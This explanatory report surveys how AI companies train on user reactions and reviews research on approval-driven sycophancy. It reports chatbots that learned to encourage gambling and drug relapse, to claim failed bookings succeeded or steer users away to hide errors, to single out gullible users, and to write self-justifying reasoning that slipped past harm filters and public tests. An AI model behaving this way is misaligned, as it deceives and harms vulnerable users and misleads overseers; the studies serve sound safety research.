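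Cursor may have continued to use live reactions, since these publications are mainly about training before release and the five-hour cycle ran on models already in use. But they suggest that live reactions refined Composer's ability and were not its main source. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2. The gains of two or three per cent from live training look small beside that difference, although the measures aren't comparable.

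Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company. In December, Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that the product had been renamed Grok Build. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, dates its launch to July. According to Cursor, the training included trillions of tokens of its data on how users and agents work with code and software tools.

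As Cursor describes it, this was content use, since Grok learned from the record of what programmers and agents did. The difference from approval filtering is small, though, because a record of coding sessions also shows which edits programmers kept. A company that used this information to select the sessions to imitate would be doing approval filtering.

### GitHub Copilot's data terms

In 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a change much like the one Anthropic made in 2025. Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026) reports that GitHub had previously said it didn't train on data from any Copilot plan. On 25 March it announced that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. The change excludes the Business and Enterprise plans, and users who had already opted out of the collection of this data for product improvement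 kept that setting.

The data GitHub lists includes prompts, the code around the user's cursor, suggestions that the user accepted or modified, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its terms therefore allow it to train models on the content of users' interactions and to reward models for users' approval, but they don't specify which it does. GitHub has used reinforcement learning to improve its model for suggesting the next edit, so it could do either.

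Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's opt-outs, GitHub's also covers ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But if a programmer uses Copilot on one of those files, the code that Copilot processes may be used for training. GitHub may also share the data with Microsoft, though not with outside AI companies for their own training.

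GitHub justified the change by citing a trial with data from Microsoft employees that had raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. This is some evidence that data from real use improves the suggestions. But GitHub itself had found that acceptance was a misleading target, so a rise in the amount of code programmers kept would have been more persuasive.

GitHub also planned to keep some data for longer. *Copilot-Umbau* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in August that GitHub would merge Copilot's web and mobile chat with its cloud agent, from 28 September at the earliest, and store the chats permanently instead of for 28 days. Long storage makes it possible to compare a suggestion with what became of the code months later, which would be a better guide to quality than a click, but it also lets the company keep programmers' conversations for as long as it likes.

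## Research that reads approval out of the chat log itself

A programmer who keeps an edit has reacted to it without clicking a rating button. Similarly, a chat user's next message often shows whether they liked the last answer. Permission to train on a conversation covers every message in it, so a company with that permission also has the user's reactions.

Suppose Joan makes $2 on each candle and pays $1,800 a month in rent. She asks a chatbot how many candles she would have to sell each month to cover the rent, and whether she could do it. The chatbot says that she needs to sell 600 and that someone with her passion will get there easily. Joan replies, "It's 900, not 600. But thank you for believing in me! Could you put the sums in a table?"

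A user's reply might correct a mistake, thank the chatbot for its encouragement and set a new task. A company can't easily keep the task and remove the feedback, because both are in the same message. What the model learns from the message depends on how the company uses it.

### How often users react in writing

Most of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators offered users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the logs (Liu, Zhang and Choi, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025).

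*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 WildChat follow-up messages by the user's attitude to the previous answer. About 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, reported more feedback. About 36% of the messages after the opening request retried it with some feedback, and under 2% expressed praise. The Meta figure is probably higher because the team's definition of feedback included merely refining a request.

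Written praise is rare, but a large chat log can still contain a lot of it. Meta AI's users give a heart to about one message in a thousand, so written praise may be around ten times as common as hearts. In the earlier example, a company gained 594,000 unrated conversations under new data terms, alongside its 10,000 rated ones. If its users wrote like WildChat's, whose conversations average 2.54 turns, the unrated conversations would contain about 915,000 follow-up messages, including some 155,000 complaints and 9,000 expressions of praise.

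Learning from these messages requires an assumption about why people write them. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which steers a frozen model towards one user's preferences, explicitly assumes that nobody can observe a user's satisfaction directly, but that users who give feedback are on average trying to get a next answer they will like better. This allows for exceptions, such as a user whose goals change.

### A reward model trained on replies

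Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a reward model. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sort the messages into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. After dropping the neutral ones, they had about 186,000 answers, each with a satisfaction level $\ell$ from 1 to 4. The reward model learned to predict the chance that a user's level would exceed 1, 2 and 3, and its score adds up those chances:

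$$R(x,y) = 1 + P(\ell>1) + P(\ell>2) + P(\ell>3)$$

The resulting score is the average level that the reward model predicts. Suppose an answer gets Joan's sum wrong and offers no encouragement, and the model gives it chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Its score is 2.3. If adding a line about her passion raises the chances to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score becomes 2.8, although the sum is still wrong. The score rises because of how the answer leaves Joan feeling when she replies. This makes it an approval reward, even though the company never asked her for a rating.

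In practice, though, users' complaints seem to steer reward models away from polished but wrong answers. One benchmark tests whether reward models prefer a correct answer to a wrong one that looks more polished. On its hardest part, the larger of Peng and colleagues' two reward models scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional ones scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to object to answers that are long but wrong. This is good evidence that users' written reactions reflect more than a preference for polish. But the benchmark doesn't test whether reward models favor flattery about the user's own plans, which users have less reason to object to.

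The positive labels are less reliable than the negative ones. Explicit praise was so scarce that the researchers also counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as positive. They relabelled a neutral message as positive, too, if it closely resembled a pleased message within two turns of it, and this reasoning held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked. Relabelling added 12,310 examples to the positive group, a 29% increase, which implies a final group of about 55,000, or three in ten of all the examples. The labelling prompt also let gpt-oss-120b judge the quality of the answer when the user's message was unclear, so labels made this way record the model's assessment rather than the user's.

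Users also sometimes complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, and so marked down a correct answer. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find these complaints and correct 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model learned to favour compliance almost regardless of the request. Its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72% to 97%.

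So a few hundred reactions can determine how a reward model treats a rare but important kind of request. The correction worked because an outside rater could check whether the complaint was justified. The researchers didn't check for undeserved thanks in the same way. That would be harder, because a grader would need to know whether Joan's prospects justified the encouragement.

They then used the reward model to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 20,000 prompts, Llama wrote eight answers, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, with the largest gains on the two that approximate people's subjective preferences. When the researchers instead used answers that Llama had written before training began, the average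 reached only 58.6. The reward model was thus much more effective with on-policy data, meaning answers written during training, which also give a model the most opportunity to discover what pleases people.

### The reply as a hint

A satisfaction score reduces Joan's reply to a number and loses its most useful part, the correction that the answer should have been 900. Jin and colleagues kept that part by asking a model to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

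The method in Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, does without the rewrite. The model reads Joan's question twice, once alone and once with her reply attached as a future message that should guide its answer. Each time, it assigns a probability to every token of the answer that Joan actually received. Training then uses the difference:

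$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $o$ is the reply, $y_i$ is a token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. If "600" has a probability of 0.4 without the reply and 0.01 with it, $A_i$ is about −3.7, and training makes "600" less likely. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns to give, without the reply, the answer it would have given with it. Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5, with hints about available tools.

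In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. Training then discourages the extra words. Unrelated replies from the user have little effect. When a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", the differences are close to zero throughout.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for their feedback. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers with a reference set, the trained model's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and no other score fell. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered performance on mathematics and coding. Training a smaller Qwen model simply to imitate the logged answers cut its win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older chatbots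 had written those answers, and users had disliked many of them.

Joan's correction gives a model little reason to influence her. Dividing $1,800 by $2 gives 900 whatever her mood, and charming her would not make "600" fit her reply any better. In another experiment by Jin and colleagues, simulated users gave this kind of feedback by pointing to the step where a mathematical solution went wrong, without supplying the right one. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

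Two weaknesses remain. If the compliment had pleased Joan so much that she never checked the sum, the model would have had no correction to learn from. And if she had confidently "corrected" a right answer, the model might have learned her mistake.

A larger problem is that the hint is the user's whole reply, including any thanks. A model shown Joan's "thank you for believing in me" is more likely to say it believes in her. If the hint makes the line about her passion three times as probable, $A_i$ is about +1.1, and training reinforces the line. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that positive reactions were among the replies that could produce strong updates. A hint used this way can create the same incentive as a satisfaction score.

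They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user values the answer. If that held in practice, training on hints would be another way of training on approval. The proof assumes that the model follows Bayes' rule in treating the reply as evidence about which answer came before it. But under that rule, the reply "It's 900, not 600" should make "600" more likely, because it is strong evidence that the answer was 600. The method works because the prompt tells the model to use the reply as guidance, so the proof is little guide to what the method rewards in practice. The researchers warn that training on replies may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that users could steer a model towards manipulative behaviour.

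Jin and colleagues' second method is closer to rewarding approval. A language model summarises a user's past conversations in a short description, or persona, and a reward model then scores 64 candidate answers partly on how well they suit the persona. Most of the preferences the researchers examined were harmless, such as a liking for expert detail or a formal tone. But a persona could also record that Joan responds well to encouragement, which would identify gameable users more directly than cues in a message.

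### A noisy signal

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that users' reactions in chat logs were an unreliable guide for training. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write new answers to users' requests, then trained two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint about the original answer in some runs and only the request in others. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, labelling praised answers good and criticised ones bad.

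The table gives their results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks, but they use different scales.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Logged answers labelled good or bad by users' reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
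| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where the first had drawn a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint as a hint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training with hints gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did much worse than training on new answers to random requests, which made no use of users' reactions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because WildBench requests usually spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. For example, a model that has learned from Joan's wish for a table might give one to the next person who asks about rent, who may not want it.

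Much of the improvement in these runs came from imitating a stronger model, which makes the value of the feedback hard to isolate. Jin and colleagues had the same model rewrite answers with and without the user's feedback. The feedback mostly taught the trained model about individual taste. Training with it raised the score from 46.3 to 52.0 on a test of predicting which answer a particular user would prefer, but only from 34.7 to 35.2 on AlpacaEval, which isn't tied to a particular user.

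Most of the gain from Jin and colleagues' method also depended on heavy filtering by an outside reward model. Without that model to screen out bad rewrites, the method gained only 2.5 points on the test of users' preferences, compared with 23.4 points with it.

Praise also had problems. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers were praised were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were pleased that the chatbot had gone along with an improper request. In a second collection, from LM Arena, some users praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks.

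Recognising a user's reaction can be difficult. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators only 55% of the time on whether a message in a full conversation was positive, negative or neither. Peng and colleagues were more satisfied with gpt-oss-120b after inspecting 200 of its labels, so newer models may make fewer of these errors. More accurate labels would not fix the cases in which the user was pleased for a bad reason.

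### Learning only from what the task required

Joan's reply would be more useful if the company could separate the correction from the thanks. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SLIFT that does this. A language model first splits the reply into single points. It then checks whether a fully valid answer to the original request could have left each point out.

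If $V(x)$ is the set of fully valid answers to request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ is the set of those that also satisfy point $c$, there are three possibilities:

- **Fix:** $V(x;c) = V(x)$. Every valid answer has to satisfy the point, as with the correct figure of 900.
- **Spec:** $V(x;c)$ is smaller than $V(x)$ but not empty. The point is a compatible extra, such as the table.
- **Null:** The point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. The instructions put "pure reaction without a requested change" here, so Joan's thanks would be discarded.

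Only a Fix changes how the model answers by default. SLIFT uses self-distillation with the Fix points as the hint, and penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. A separate component learns from the Spec points. It reads a request and a draft answer, then either leaves the draft unchanged or suggests a change. It is instructed not to assume a preference it can't observe.

Of the methods here, this one rewards an answer least for changing the user. The model that sorts the points is given the original request and the point, but not the answer Joan received. It is also instructed not to treat a user's later request for something as evidence that the task required it. If an answer convinces Joan that her business will succeed, her delight doesn't affect training.

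Approval could still get in by other routes. If Joan wrote "be more encouraging", the sorter might well treat this as a Spec, and the second component could learn to suggest encouragement for similar requests. The sorter also makes mistakes. An independent language model checked 500 points from real conversations that the sorter had marked as Fix, and gave the same label to 84% of them. It labelled 44 as optional extras and 22 as Null.

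Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on conversations from the dataset that Peng and colleagues had built. Qwen3-8B classified about 19% of the points as Fix (those that should change a model's default behaviour), 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 82.6% to 86.4%, and its AlpacaEval win rate from 44.5% to 47.7%.

Self-distillation with the whole reply as the hint lowered those scores to 79.8% and 41.8%. This conflicts with Kleine Buening and colleagues' results, in which the same method improved the same model. The two teams used different conversations, and Li and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, so either difference could be the cause. Li and colleagues' results support sorting feedback, but they don't show how much of the gain came from ignoring praise, because the team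 didn't test putting back only the discarded reactions.

The same study compared feedback from real and simulated users. It counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific and actionable and helped diagnose the problem. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks, and real users on about 50%. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore get much less usable feedback from real ones.

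### Training again on new reactions

The people in WildChat were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model trained on their conversations years later did not influence those reactions, though it can still learn from a reward model which answers tend to produce them. The incentive to give answers that users approve of becomes stronger when a company releases the trained model, collects users' replies and trains on them, because the model's own effects on users then become part of its next training signal.

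Jin and colleagues expect "major gains" from a model that keeps learning from its conversations after release, and Peng and colleagues propose reward models that "coevolve" with new interactions. Nie and colleagues already ran such a cycle for Meta's AI characters, using the latest user traffic for each new version.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent while people are using it. A grading model reads each user reply and scores the agent's previous answer +1, −1 or 0. It also checks whether the reply contains a correction that could serve as a hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces a reward but no hint, while "you should have checked the file first" can produce both. The system trains on both signals because few replies contain a useful hint, but every reply can receive a score.

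That is a sensible reason to keep the score, but it is also the part that an agent can raise by pleasing the user. In the researchers' simulations, the agent adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions. That speed is useful if the user prefers short answers, but the agent might learn just as quickly that Joan likes to hear that it believes in her.

Li and colleagues tried a smaller version of this cycle with simulated users. They trained Qwen3-8B on one batch of feedback, released it on new tasks and trained it again on the replies. SLIFT raised its average score from 49.2 to 53.1 after the first round and 54.9 after the second, while self-distillation from whole replies reached 50.1 and then 50.6. Sorting therefore still helped when the feedback was about the model's own latest answers. But the researchers measured how well the model did its tasks, not whether it flattered or misled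 anyone, and two rounds may be too few for such habits to develop.

Corrections and thanks should change differently over many rounds. Once the model stops saying 600, Joan has nothing left to correct, so that part of the signal disappears. Her thanks can continue for as long as the encouragement works, and stronger encouragement may bring warmer thanks. A company that sees fewer corrections still has to find out why, because users also stop correcting a model when they no longer notice its mistakes.

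## Training on simulated users who reward harmful answers, and what real users approve of

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues had already tested for the harm to users that Li and colleagues didn't measure. They wanted to know what a chatbot learns when users' ratings are its only reward and some users approve of answers that harm them. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. Language models played the users, because testing on real people, some of them with addictions, would have been expensive and hard to justify.

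### Training on simulated thumbs

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations, in 28 variants across four settings. In each round, the chatbot responded to a sample of these, and a language model taking the user's point of view rated each response from 1 to 10.

The simulated users did not reliably follow the instruction to give only an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers therefore ranked each round's conversations by rating, counted the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

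Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then trained the chatbot on these labels. KTO makes thumbs-up answers more probable and thumbs-down answers less probable, relative to a fixed earlier copy of the model. An answer's effect on training weakens once its probability is far from the copy's, so a few odd examples can't dominate.

The updated model wrote the answers for the next round, which kept the data on-policy and let small changes build up.

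### What the chatbot learned in each setting

At first, every simulated user was gameable.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Bookings | Asks for a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
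| Risky acts | Is unsure whether to try something such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model had mostly behaved well, though it gave some bad advice on risky acts and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

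In the booking setting, users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. They couldn't see that the booking had failed, so a false confirmation pleased them. The chatbot could also avoid mentioning the error by making the user doubt the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The risky acts are the clearest case of a chatbot earning reward by changing the user. If the simulated user went ahead with the act, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic as a general rule. A chatbot trained in this setting also lied about bookings, although its training had not included any.

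### Two users in a hundred

Real users are unlikely to all approve of a therapist who encourages a gambling habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which most users rated good advice higher. The chatbot could see notes on each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The notes on gameable users, who rewarded harmful advice, suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on other users suggested that they were independent.

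Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when their share was even smaller.

Such a small group may have mattered partly because of how the researchers simulated thumbs ratings. If they ranked both kinds of user together, as their published algorithm suggests, and the gameable users gave the highest ratings, then 2% of the conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples ($2/6.25$). Real ratings could be similarly lopsided, because people who feel strongly about an answer are more likely to rate it.

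A sceptic might say that notes calling a user gullible gave the game away. The researchers tested this with populations in which half the users were gameable:

- They removed the notes but left fairly clear clues in the user's message. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- They made the clues hard to spot. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
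- They gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the later conversation could reveal the difference. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
- They restored the notes but made favourite colour the only difference. The chatbot learned to exploit people who liked red and spare those who liked blue.

The model also learned faster with colours than with gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, and so less likely to produce a harmful answer by chance. The colour result is more troubling for anyone testing a chatbot, because a tester might pose as a gullible user but would be unlikely to mention a red armband.

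The 20% figure would probably fall if gameable users were rarer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, flattery raised the expected reward only when the chance that a user was gameable exceeded one in eight. If 2% of users are gameable and the opening message gives no clue, a chatbot earns the highest expected reward by answering candidly at first and waiting for the user to reveal more.

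### How the chatbot justified itself

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done in training. They gave it two versions of the same user, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to stay awake at work. When the notes about him described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot wrote that a relapse would hurt his family. When they described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job, and that agreeing would "keep him coming back to therapy".

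The reasoning almost always justified the answer as being for the user's own good, even when this meant misreading the notes. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". A company that searched the reasoning for bad intentions to detect manipulation would therefore mostly find concern for the user.

The chatbot's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it was aiming at, because a model's written reasoning need not match the process that produced its answer. The researchers also got detailed reasons only with a prompt they describe as very extreme, which told the chatbot to keep questioning its own motives.

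### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried to block the worst results of training on ratings by mixing in ordinary safety data, including the comparisons that Anthropic had collected from its early crowdworkers. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. The safety examples were probably too unlike those conversations, so the chatbot could learn from both without conflict.

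The other remedy was to filter the conversations before each round of training. GPT-4o-mini removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, even if the user had liked them. The researchers tried a plain instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

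In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding one counted as deception, but the judge still missed this subtler tactic. The result was arguably worse, because a traveller will discover a false confirmation by the time they reach the airport but may never realise that a remark about the weather was meant to hide a fault.

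The filter also failed in therapy and politics, but in a different way. There the judge recognised the harmful conversations, and those it let through were mostly mild. But the chatbot learned to behave much worse than the examples it trained on, probably because they still showed which direction users preferred. If slightly more encouragement gets a thumbs-up in many borderline cases, the model learns to encourage users, even in ways the judge would have filtered out.

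GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current model used as the judge would probably detect more of the nudging. A better judge might not have prevented the therapy result, though, unless it also removed the borderline cases.

### Tests that missed the change

The researchers then gave the trained chatbots three public tests. The first measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong answer. The second measures whether the model's comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution become kinder when the user claims to have written it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence in a toxic way.

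Training on gameable users often left these scores unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% were, there were no differences. This isn't surprising, since none of the tests includes a gambler asking for permission to place one more bet. Mixing in safety data improved the scores, so a company relying on these tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked, even though the therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful habits.

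A language model can find the problem by reading the chatbot's answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, at least when the harm is blatant. Only the developer has those prompts, so an outside tester can't run the same check. OpenAI's later practice of testing new models on recent ChatGPT conversations comes closer to that check than a public test does.

### Larger models and longer conversations

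Williams and colleagues found a rise in harmful behaviour similar to Llama's in Google's Gemma-2 models at three sizes. The largest has 27 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, compared with Llama's eight billion. They spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma, so they regard those results as a lower bound.

The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable, and the chatbots became no more harmful than those trained on conversations of one or two turns. The researchers blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether longer conversations allow more gradual manipulation.

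Today's commercial chatbots are far more capable than any of these models, so they might identify gameable users from subtler clues. But they have also had much more safety training, and results from 2024 can't show which difference matters more.

### How far to trust simulated users

The most serious objection is that the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions. A prompt told the gameable users to be pleased by harmful encouragement, so the experiment assumed their approval. It does show how easily a chatbot discovers such users and how hard it is to stop it from doing so.

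The simulation also made learning easier than it would be in a real product. Every conversation received a rating, whereas real users rate very few. Meta and OpenAI combined approval with other rewards, but the simulation rewarded only approval, apart from the pull towards the earlier model and whatever the remedies added.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones. They list ordinary reasons why some would, including that people like validation, that some harm appears only later, and that users can't see some of the chatbot's actions.

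The researchers also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. This is suggestive at most, because those platforms offer companionship and so may attract more vulnerable people, and nobody has traced the harmful replies to the training.

The reply depends on a factual question that simulations can't answer, which is whether real people approve of answers that may harm them.

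### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such answers in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead author and most of the data came from Anthropic. The team studied disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

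Anthropic illustrates the idea with a case close to Joan's, in which someone is deciding whether to quit a job and Claude gives them wrong ideas about how well they would suit other roles. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what happened to the person afterwards, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user.

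A small Claude model first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check of 350 gradings, it chose the same level as a human 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers graded more than 500,000 others from late 2024 to late 2025 in the same way. Users had given each of these a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers compared the thumbs-up rate in each group with the rate across all rated conversations.

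| Potential harm | Severe cases | Moderate or severe cases | Approval of moderate or severe cases | Approval where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | Above average | Above average |
| Borrowed value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 0.5% | Above average | Below average |
| Actions handed over to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 0.9% | Above average | Below average |

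The rates are low overall but vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude answered claims of persecution or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED".

Sharma and colleagues also found moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval, in about 31,000 conversations, or 2.1%. This is very close to the share of gameable users in the simulation. A company training on its logs would have many vulnerable users in them, though a vulnerable person isn't necessarily gameable, and one person may have had many of these conversations.

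The higher approval appeared for all three kinds of potential harm and across all topics, so it can't be only that people rate more kindly when they discuss relationships. It is good evidence that companies can't rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to identify potentially harmful conversations.

It is weaker evidence that people approved *because* of the disempowering answers. Nobody saw an alternative answer to the same message, so we don't know whether people would have given candid answers as many thumbs-up. Each rating covered a whole conversation, which could run to more than a hundred exchanges. Someone who has confided in Claude at that length probably liked it already. People who rate conversations are also not typical of all users.

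### Approval after regret

Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words in ways that went against their own values, or of having adopted its value judgments. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

The reversal in ratings is partly built into the measure. The researchers used expressions of regret as one of the main signs that harm had occurred, and people who came back to complain are bound to give lower ratings than average. The reversal therefore doesn't establish that ratings correct themselves once people see the consequences. The measure also misses people who sent such a message, regretted it and never returned to the conversation.

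The result for value judgments is especially uncertain because the researchers found no such cases among the 1.5 million conversations and had no confirmed example to check that part of the grading against.

False beliefs are the more informative case, because people can act on them without ever regretting it. Users who acted on false beliefs cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them went on believing, and the group's approval stayed above average. A reward based on later satisfaction, of the kind OpenAI has considered, would therefore fail to penalise delusions that users still hold, although it would penalise messages they regret sending.

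### Experiments on flattery

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of an answer from the kind of person who receives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest of these, with 2,405 American participants across three studies.

In one study, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or find them at fault. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 0.46 points (about 9%) higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

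The preference is real but modest. The reported margin of error suggests that a person from the flattered group would give a higher rating than one from the criticised group about 59% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues got similar results in two studies in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. These participants preferred sycophantic replies by 0.64 and 0.90 points. When they wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

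The participants who imagined these quarrels had nothing at stake, yet they preferred flattery at least as strongly as people discussing their own lives. The studies differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that a personal stake is irrelevant, but it suggests that a company would gain little by replacing users' ratings with those of contractors who imagine themselves in Joan's place. The finding may not apply to contractors asked whether the advice is sound, which is a different task. A chatbot with no information about a contractor also still can't tailor its flattery to the person giving the rating.

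The effects also held across age, personality and familiarity with AI, so the problem may not be limited to the gameable 2% of users. A small minority may approve of encouragement to steal medicine, but a mild preference for being told one was right seems widespread, and a chatbot trained on that preference wouldn't have to target particular users.

### What people were comparing flattery with

The main weakness of these experiments is that people may have disliked the critical chatbot simply because it condemned them. In the live chats described in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, that chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The team did not include a neutral chatbot, and found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

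In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

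That suggests the wording of the question matters, which is encouraging for a company that wants to keep using ratings. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between feeling understood and getting good advice. If a company asked separately whether the advice was useful, the ratings might reward flattery less, though people can misjudge usefulness too.

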